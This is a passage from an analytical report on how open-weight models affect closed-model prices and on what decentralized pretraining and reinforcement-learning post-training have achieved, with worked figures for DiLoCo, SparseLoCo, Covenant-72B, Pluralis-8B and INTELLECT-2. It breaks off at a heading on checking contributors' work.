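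*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used a longer run of OpenRouter prices and added data from Microsoft's cloud service. Among models with the same score on the Intelligence Index, open ones were about 87% cheaper after allowing for differences such as the model's age and how much text it can take in. Hosts changed an open model's price in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by use, while closed models' prices changed in 0.9%.

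Closed labs mostly keep a model at its launch price and then sell a better one at the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. The effect of open weights is therefore hard to detect, because few price cuts to existing closed models would follow each open release even if competition were making the labs improve their new models faster. This pricing pattern also weakens Du's claim that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors, which his paper does not test.

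Demirer and colleagues also found that hosts compete less than the simple argument assumes. Prices for the same open model sometimes varied widely between hosts. When a host cut its price by 1%, its sales of that model rose by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. If customers saw hosts as interchangeable, a host could have won most of the business with a small cut. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers may never compare them, so h can stay above the cost of serving the model.

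The price customers paid depended heavily on the task. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimization. Most users of new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet switched from older versions, and few came from other companies' models. This suggests that d is large for Anthropic's customers and probably close to zero for many translation customers.

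### The long fall in the price of GPT-4-level output

The price of a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen enormously, but estimates of how much differ widely. Mozilla estimates that it fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or about 3 per year. Demirer and colleagues estimate a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or roughly 32 per year. The result depends on which models count as equal to GPT-4 and on how one combines input and output prices. Both estimates follow the cheapest model available at each date, so a single low-priced model can change them a lot.

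In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) make the best attempt to separate the causes of falling prices. They calculated what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens it used by its price at the time. Then they estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell, first for all models and then for open ones alone. They assumed that hosts already sell open models at close to cost, so any faster fall among all models should come from shrinking profit margins. Finally, they removed the part of the open models' decline due to cheaper chips and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

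The table shows the yearly factor by which each cause reduced the cost. The factors for competition come from dividing the study's two overall rates.

| Cause | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

By this method, better algorithms were the largest cause of the fall in price on both tests. Competition accounts for about 9% of the fall on the science questions and 37% on the mathematics, measured on a logarithmic scale. These figures are very uncertain. On the science questions, the 90% range is 2.4 to 11.5 for the overall fall and 2.2 to 9.6 for open models alone, so competition may have contributed nothing there. Any effect of competition includes rivalry among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as pressure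 from open models.

Open releases might also have lowered prices in a way that this method would count as algorithmic progress. Du attributes much of the fall in prices to designs like that of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek published a description of its design, and any closed lab that learned from it could cut its own costs. This would be a benefit of openness, although a company could publish its methods without releasing weights.

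The causes of the price cuts in May 2024 are hard to separate. Du finds that prices began falling faster that month and credits competition. DeepSeek had just released its V2 model, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance soon made deep cuts, according to *Prices Tumble*. But OpenAI also launched GPT-4o that month at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. When Meta published its largest Llama model in July, Microsoft sold it for $16 per million output tokens, $1 more than GPT-4o had cost at launch, so the Llama model is very unlikely to have forced OpenAI's price that low.

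### Prices at the top

OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026 suggest that open models put much more pressure on the prices of cheaper closed models than on those of the best ones. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the price of its cheapest new model, Luna, by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and that of its middle model, Terra, by 20%, to $12. OpenAI didn't change the price of its best model, Sol.

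OpenAI credited more efficient systems for the price cuts, and The Information had reported in a headline a month earlier that the company had halved its inference costs. But lower running costs alone don't explain why customers of Luna, the cheapest model, got nearly all the benefit. That makes more sense if they had good alternatives and Sol's customers didn't. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which open competition has a similar effect. Customers with little to gain from quality take the free model, those with the most to gain stay with the premium one, and the closed firm cuts prices for those in between. This only partly fits OpenAI's cuts, which were deepest at the bottom of its range instead of the middle.

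Many of the alternatives to Luna were closed. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) lists three cheap Gemini models that Google released in July, and Grok 4.5 at the price OpenAI had first charged for Luna. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its own prices. Open models probably added to the pressure on Luna's price, but nobody has shown how much.

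Anthropic's prices follow a similar pattern over a longer period. In June 2025 it charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 (Willison, 2025). By August 2026 it charged $25 for Opus 4.8 and $50 for the newer Fable 5. Opus became much cheaper as it stopped being Anthropic's best model, like the older drug in Alderson's comparison.

Developers of closed models can also undercut each other at the top of the market. Mozilla noted that Kimi K3 scored two points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of its price. K3 scored three points below the model then leading the index, at 60% of that model's price. The leader, also a closed model, therefore scored one point higher than Fable 5 at half the price. It was already putting more pressure on Fable 5's price than K3 was, at least for customers who cared mainly about the score.

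Du reaches the same conclusion about top prices from 62 price records between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but showed no clear trend for flagships. These figures overstate the contrast because Du defines a flagship partly as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model whose price fell below that would drop out of the group.

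Better evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The price of a fixed level of quality was falling quickly, but people who always wanted the best model had to pay for larger models and longer reasoning.

The evidence therefore suggests that released weights cap the prices of models a step or more behind the best, but only loosely limit prices at the frontier. The tighter cap may apply to more customers over time. Zack Kass, who used to run OpenAI's commercial operations, told Axios that "at some point, the next model doesn't matter to you". Once an open model is good enough for a customer's work, a better closed model does not increase d for that customer.

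### When the open price rises

The ceiling also rises if hosts have to charge more. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price per million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The price of its smaller V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times, Fortune (2026) reported. At peak hours, V4-Flash's output then cost more than that of OpenAI's Luna.

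The widely reported 1,100% increase applied only to input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored, whose price rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. V4-Pro's new peak price was also close to the $3.48 that DeepSeek had charged before a discount, according to devtake. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Those hours fall at night in New York, so an American office would mostly have paid the lower rate.

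Even so, a customer in New York was paying more than twice as much as before. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open model's list price, though DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025) had announced the end of off-peak discounts a year earlier. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably". Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* connects the change to a shortage of computing power.

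A chip shortage weakens the whole argument, because a host whose chips are all busy gains nothing by undercutting DeepSeek. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the best closed labs will always get the most intelligence for a given cost, because they design their models, software and machines to work together. If he is right, a shortage would hurt hosts of open models more than closed labs.

Public weights still limited what DeepSeek could charge, because anyone with spare chips could have kept selling the V4-Pro it had published in April. But Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the improved V4-Pro released with the price rise was at first available only through DeepSeek's own service. Customers who wanted that version initially had to pay DeepSeek's price.

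Licences can keep prices up for longer than a shortage does. Hosts of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement with the developer once their revenue passes $20 million, and the developer can ask for a fee. Suppose it costs a host $5 to produce a million tokens with K3. Without a fee, competition would push the price towards $5. If Moonshot demanded $8 per million tokens from every large host, none could charge less than $13 without losing money. For a customer who thinks Fable is worth $35 more than K3, the most Anthropic could charge would rise from $40 to $48.

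Small hosts are exempt, so a few customers could still get K3 for about $5. According to Alderson, Moonshot had asked only that very large users of the earlier Kimi K2.6 display the model's name in their products. DeepSeek instead made its licence more permissive, so its models may hold down prices more than K3 does, even where K3 is better.

### Whether decentralized pretraining has moved a price

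A new open model lowers the ceiling on closed-model prices only if it offers some customers a better deal than any model they could already get. Suppose a customer would pay at most $48 for a closed model if the only alternative were K3, and at most $45 if it were V4-Pro, given each alternative's price and quality. With both available, the ceiling for that customer is $45. A third open model that would limit the price to $60 on its own doesn't lower that ceiling, no matter who trained it.

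INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B therefore have to compete with Qwen and DeepSeek before they can push down the price of Claude or GPT. Nagle and Yue find that six open models account for most of the cases in which an open model was both better and cheaper than a popular closed one: DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen 3 235B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. Each was trained by a single company. The open models involved in the price war of 2026 also came from companies with their own clusters. It is very unlikely that a model from decentralized pretraining has affected the price of a closed one.

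A model trained through decentralized training could help hold down prices if companies stopped releasing their weights, since it might then become the best open alternative. But it would have to offer better value than cheap closed models like Luna, and its makers would have to publish the weights. Pluralis's design rules out publication because it makes the weights impossible to extract.

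## What decentralized pretraining has achieved

Models from decentralized pretraining have lagged behind Qwen and DeepSeek largely because the training runs were small. A few years ago, slow connections would have ruled out even runs of that size. Engineers have since cut the traffic between machines by a factor of several thousand, and finding enough machines is now the harder problem.

### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

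The simplest way to split training across machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model to reduce its errors on that text. The machines average their gradients, make the same adjustment and move on to the next batch.

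Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 if each machine had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, and the data has to travel both up and down. One exchange would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

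DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which means about 235,000 exchanges. Together they would take about 5,000 years.

A lab that trains across several data centres can avoid this by buying better connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry six petabits per second, 100 million times as much as the home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Independent owners of computers can't lay their own fibre, so they have to send less data.

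### Exchanging results less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets machines work alone for longer. Each round begins with every machine holding the same weights, θ. Machine r trains on its own data for H steps, called inner steps, and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ. It then calculates how far it has moved:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

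Researchers call Δᵣ a pseudo-gradient, because the next step treats it as a gradient even though it combines the results of many steps. The machines share their pseudo-gradients, and all make the same outer update:

new θ = θ − α × (average of all the Δᵣ)

Here α controls the size of the update. Suppose a weight starts at 10, one machine moves it to 8, and another moves it to 9. The pseudo-gradients are 2 and 1, and their average is 1.5. If α is 1, both machines start the next round with that weight at 8.5.

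According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found that machines could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Taking 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500, but the DeepSeek-V3 example would still need about ten years of communication.

The method also wastes some computation, because machines that train alone drift apart, and averaging only partly repairs this. The waste grows with the number of machines. Going from one to eight has the same effect on quality as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, a run with n machines needs about

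1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

times as much computation as a centralized one. That is 1.8 times for 20 machines and 6 times for 10,000, the figure that Epoch AI gives. The second estimate stretches a result from eight machines a very long way, so the true cost could be quite different.

### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used a method called SparseLoCo to combine DiLoCo's long rounds with heavy compression. Each machine, or peer, took 30 inner steps per round, then divided its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, rounded to 2 bits each.

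The sender must also transmit each number's position in the block, which takes 12 bits because there are 4,096 possible positions. A block therefore shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, a factor of about 146.

Sending one number in 64 would do a lot of damage if the rest simply disappeared. SparseLoCo limits the damage with error feedback, which means that each peer keeps a record, e, of what it hasn't yet sent. In each round it does the following:

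total = 0.95 × e + Δ

sent = the largest numbers in the total, rounded

new e = total − sent

Suppose a weight needs a change of 0.3 in every round, but the peer only sends changes above 0.8. In the first round the peer records 0.3, and in the second 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585. In the third round the total reaches about 0.86, so the peer sends it. Small but consistent changes can therefore build up until they are sent, though the factor of 0.95 shrinks the unsent total by 5% every round.

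The whole model has 72 billion parameters, so an uncompressed update at 4 bytes (32 bits) per parameter would be 288 gigabytes. The table shows how compression affects the upload at 110 megabits per second, the limit that Lidin and colleagues give.

| | Uncompressed | Compressed 146 times |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one peer's update | 288 GB | About 2 GB |
| Upload time at 110 Mb/s | 5.8 hours | About 2 minutes 20 seconds |

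Since peers sent updates only once every 30 steps, the total saving over ordinary training was 30 × 146, or about 4,400 times.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took even less time than this, an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, which would keep the chips busy 94.5% of the time. But 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds. Each peer also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, that would take ten minutes and leave the chips idle for about a third of the time. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight chips instead of the whole peer, but that is a guess. Even ten minutes would be workable, and far better than hours of uploading for every 40-second step.

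The designers of an open run must also deal with strangers who may send useless or harmful updates. Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet, which sampled the updates and measured whether each one reduced the model's errors on a small amount of text. It also checked whether an update helped more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. A participant whose update helped more with the other text had probably copied someone else's work, and received a negative score. Gauntlet also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

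### Splitting the layers

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer needs enough memory for the whole model, so home computers can't train large models. The problem is worse for models like DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This makes training cheaper in a data centre, but over the internet every peer would still have to store and update all 671 billion. With Covenant's compression, one update would be about 18 gigabytes and take 22 minutes to upload.

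The alternative is to split the model's layers between machines, as Pluralis does, and pass corrections back through the layers after each piece of text. This suits large models because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic each machine does, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Between two groups of layers, Pluralis-8B produces 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, a 4,096-token passage comes to 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, the minimum speed Pluralis required. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that these 5,120 numbers can always be computed from about 51 others. Each machine sends only the 51, and the next machine reconstructs the rest exactly. This hundredfold reduction cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds at the same speed,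 plus network latency. Avraham and colleagues report that, in practice, a typical machine in the middle of the chain spent 139 milliseconds on communication for every 276 milliseconds of computing.

The copies of each group of layers also drifted apart, so every 20 steps the machines that held them averaged a different 5% of their weights in the background, covering all the weights in 400 steps. When the researchers deliberately disrupted the averaging in a smaller model, training slowed noticeably once fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round.

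Decentralization made training moderately less efficient. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated speed would have. The machines with the longest network delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because the distant machines more often had slower graphics cards.

The comparison of quality is less complete. The public run's training error stayed slightly above that of a reference run in an ordinary cluster. Both runs used the same 51-number restriction and partial averaging, so the comparison measures only the damage from unreliable machines and connections, not how much better the model might have been without those restrictions. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000.

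### The people and hardware behind each run

Early volunteer projects were tiny by today's standards but showed that decentralized pretraining could work. In one project described by Long and colleagues, volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained on 1 trillion tokens in 2024. Prime Intellect chose the participants, who together supplied up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent around eight minutes exchanging results, even though they did so only once every 100 training steps and sent only 8 bits per number.

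Covenant-72B had over seven times as many parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training without approval, but each peer needed a professional server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100. On average, about 17 of the 70 or more peers contributed to each round, and the organizers capped contributors at 20 per round. Peers exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, instead of sending them directly to one another.

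Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular picture of people lending their gaming PCs. Pluralis trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, with help from 330 machines contributed by 176 operators. Of the machines, 55% had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the 5090. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips to make the test harder. Still, the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times more than a gaming PC, so many of the gaming cards were probably in professional servers.

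### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and three that companies or research groups had trained in single clusters. One of the first two was an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge has science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage.

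| Model | Where it was trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 1T | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 1.2T | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1T | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 2T | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | One cluster | 1.4T | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2T | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

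MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Consilience scored no better than that, and INTELLECT-1 scored only slightly better. Covenant-72B was a real advance because it roughly matched Llama 2 70B after training on about half as many tokens.

This doesn't prove that internet training is as effective as training in a cluster. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant AI could use better-filtered web text than Meta had then. It also finished pretraining on higher-quality data, 27% of which was instructions and answers. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data both ways. Lidin and colleagues did that only at small scale, where their method did well.

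Covenant AI's chat version of Covenant-72B has a similar record. It scored 26.3% on a test of competition mathematics, against 10.7% for Llama 2's chat model and 19.1% for LLM360 K2's. But on simpler word problems it scored 63.9%, against 79.0% for LLM360 K2's.

*ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, calls Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but perhaps "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Anthropic competes with open models, but the assessment seems fair. Pretraining used passages of 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, and later training extended this to about 8,000 tokens, while customers in 2026 expect a model to read a whole codebase.

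INTELLECT-1 is further behind. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the index where Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. That would put it level with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from about the same time as INTELLECT-1.

The run convincingly demonstrated the system, but the quality of Pluralis-8B is harder to judge, partly because Pluralis ended training early. Training programs normally make large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones towards the end, and much of the final improvement comes as the adjustments shrink. Pluralis scheduled this decrease over 154,900 steps, enough to use its whole dataset, but stopped after 60,000, leaving the model unfinished.

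### What the organizers did next

None of the three organizers has simply repeated its run on a larger scale. Prime Intellect trained a later model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster, although it also organized reinforcement learning across many independent machines. By October 2026 it was selling computing power and tools for AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent rewrote its own software in two weeks, using more than 2,000 agents and 200 billion tokens. Prime Intellect may return to decentralized pretraining, but for this project it needed a capable open model and used GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, a company with its own cluster.

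When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder said that the team would continue decentralized training elsewhere and announce new projects soon, according to The Block. Pluralis has continued this kind of work most directly, with a 13-billion-parameter run that it started in September. That model would have to train on about 6 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Pluralis-8B, to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

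### How much computation the runs used

The earlier rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, allows a rough comparison of training compute with centralized runs. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the table counts only the parameters used.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6B | 0.5T | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.05 |
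| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Consilience, early version | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 23.6B | 15.1T | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 |
| Marin | 23B | 18T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 |

Pluralis measured its own run at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, close to the estimate. The figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, comes from Epoch AI's statement that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 100 times larger. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the frontier has advanced since then. Epoch estimates that the largest data centres could sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second by the end of 2025. At that rate, one such data centre could do 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than 5,000 times the total for Covenant-72B.

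Renting enough chips for any of the decentralized runs would also be fairly cheap. At the speed and price assumed earlier for K2-Horizon, the computation would cost about $40,000 for Pluralis-8B, $80,000 for INTELLECT-1 and $660,000 for Covenant-72B. The machines in Pluralis-8B, including the company's own, had a combined rated speed equal to about 40 H200s. Allowing for the efficiency lost to decentralization, about 25 H200s in one building could have done the same work in the same 40 days.

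By these figures, a small company could have paid for any of the three runs, so pooling hardware has not yet given people computing power they couldn't otherwise get. The organizers did learn how to train models over the internet, which may be worth far more than the models.

In September 2026 Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters on GPUs donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The run would use about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B did. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest training run ever conducted openly and live, and gives 1 December as the end date for pretraining. But the run relies on a single donor, and supporters of decentralized training want to avoid depending on patrons.

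### Twenty times a year

The best argument for expecting much larger runs is their past growth. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would gain on the frontier by a factor of 4 every year and make up a gap of about 2,000 in five and a half years, because

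4^5.5 ≈ 2,000

That would be around the middle of 2031. Epoch itself doubted that the networks could find enough computing power to catch up this decade.

It was more optimistic about the technology. INTELLECT-1 had reduced communication only by using long rounds and 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would make each update eight times smaller, so the same connections could handle a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so this would allow 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computation. Exchanging results while the chips keep working could double the feasible model size, which would multiply the computation by another factor of 4.

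Covenant-72B later supported part of this reasoning by training a model 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1 with less waiting. But the two improvements together would allow a run of only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around one-thirtieth of Grok 4's. Epoch thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but this view depends on combining further methods that nobody has tested together at that size.

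Epoch then looked to Folding@home for evidence of how many machines people might contribute. Its peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, sustained for 100 days, would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times what DeepSeek-V3 used, and similar to what frontier models of GPT-4's generation used. This comparison overstates what volunteers could contribute to training, because Folding@home gave each of them a separate job, so their machines rarely had to wait for one another. The peak also depended on the pandemic.

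The Bitcoin comparison gives a much higher limit. Epoch values the network's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, which would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin miners gain nothing from working in the same building, while a training run loses efficiency when its chips are far apart. If internet training is 63% as efficient as a cluster, its organizers can afford to pay only 63% as much per chip-hour. Owners who can rent their chips to a lab or a host will usually earn more that way, so the networks will mostly get hardware that would otherwise be idle.

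Decentralized training may have many chips to draw on. Epoch counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, while the largest data centre had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. But if 300,000 chips joined as 37,500 peers of eight chips each, a rough formula for DiLoCo suggests they would need almost 8 times as much computation as a central cluster. Larger groups would waste less computation, but only a few organizations could supply them.

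From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their fast growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because runs growing 20-fold a year would reach the lower limit in about 16 months and the upper one in less than three years. The growth could last longer only if it slowed.

The growth also started from a small base. If the largest runs of 2025 were 600,000 times bigger than those of 2020, the 2020 runs used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H200 could do in about 40 minutes. At that scale, an organizer can make a run many times larger just by recruiting a dozen people with good servers.

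Epoch probably also overestimated the size of the largest network, Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. It put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But according to Lidin and colleagues, each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, with 30 steps per round. With 20 peers, a round processed 236 million tokens, which required about 10²⁰ operations, and lasted just over 21 minutes. The actual speed was therefore about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch's figure may be the chips' theoretical speed.

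The runs since December 2025 have fallen well short of the trend. Epoch estimated that the largest decentralized runs up to then had used no more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest well-documented run to finish since then is Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and it was already under way when Epoch published its forecast. Pluralis-8B used about one-eighteenth as much compute. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to the end of 2026, the compute record for decentralized runs rose about eightfold, or less than threefold a year. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, decentralized training has been falling further behind.

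A handful of runs can't establish a new trend, and one ambitious project could quickly surpass them. A run as large as DeepSeek-V3's looks achievable. With 140 peers like Covenant's, it would take about ten weeks, or 100 days if the waste grows with the number of peers as it does for DiLoCo. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost about $5 million in a central cluster and perhaps $7 million over the internet. Covenant AI sold $10.2 million worth of tokens when it left Bittensor, so these projects could afford such a run. But DeepSeek-V3 is already two years old, and its successor is free to download.

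## Decentralized post-training on released base models

A group with pooled computers could download a model that a company like DeepSeek has already pretrained and do only the post-training, deciding for itself what to teach the model.

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized post-training run up to the end of 2025 was INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect organized that spring. It used reinforcement learning, which is much easier to spread across the internet than pretraining.

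### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

Reinforcement learning consists of two jobs that separate machines can do. Some machines have the model attempt problems, and others use the scored attempts to adjust the weights. INTELLECT-2 used a method from DeepSeek called GRPO, in which the model tries each problem several times. Every attempt gets an advantage, A, which is roughly

A = its score − the average score of all attempts at that problem

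Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

Each machine that makes attempts needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text, but it does not need to communicate with the other machines. In pretraining, every machine has to share its changes to the weights, and methods like DiLoCo only make this less frequent.

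Generating attempts also takes up most of the computing time. Epoch AI explains that a chip generates one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights from memory, so generation takes more GPU-hours than the amount of arithmetic suggests.

Many attempts are also useless for training. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When the model has a chance p of solving the problem, this happens with probability

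p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of 16 attempts will almost never all succeed or all fail. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, so the network has to make more than 100 attempts, on average, to get one useful group with both successes and failures. Harder problems therefore shift even more of the work to the scattered machines that generate the attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as updating the weights, or roughly 80% of the total.

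Contributors can also use slightly old weights, because a correct answer is still correct if an earlier version of the model wrote it. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the post that launched the run, describes a test in which a small model learned just as well when its attempts came from weights four updates old. Jaghouar and colleagues add that this model had 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the result may not hold for large models that generate long chains of reasoning.

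### One round of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team had released. Prime Intellect collected 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems whose answers a program could check. It invited outsiders to generate attempts at these problems and updated the weights on its own cluster.

At the start of each round, the cluster sent the latest weights, a 62-gigabyte file, to relay servers, and contributors downloaded them from there. Each contributor's machine received a selection of problems, attempted them, scored its attempts and uploaded the results. Prime Intellect's validators checked a sample of the uploads and expelled any machine whose file they rejected. When the cluster had 4,096 acceptable attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, it used them to update the weights eight times.

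Jaghouar and colleagues give timings for two experiments. They asked the model to think for up to 4,000 tokens in the first and up to 10,000 in the main one.

| Stage | Shorter thinking | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new weights to contributors | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting enough checked attempts | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Updating the weights | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

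A full set of attempts based on new weights reached the cluster 36 to 43 minutes after it produced those weights. The cluster needed a new set every 21 or 22 minutes, so it trained on attempts from weights about two rounds old. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the cluster's chips spent very little time idle.

According to Prime Intellect, a machine with four RTX 3090s, a gaming card from 2020, was powerful enough to take part. Participants also had little data to upload. A 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes of text and its proof adds another 80, so a round came to about half a gigabyte across the entire network.

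Downloading was harder because every contributor needed all 62 gigabytes. The average speed was 590 megabits per second. A contributor with a 100-megabit home connection would need 83 minutes for the download, and the cluster would complete nearly four more rounds before that contributor could start. People with fast connections therefore still have an advantage, even though the cluster keeps working during downloads.

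### Checking strangers' work

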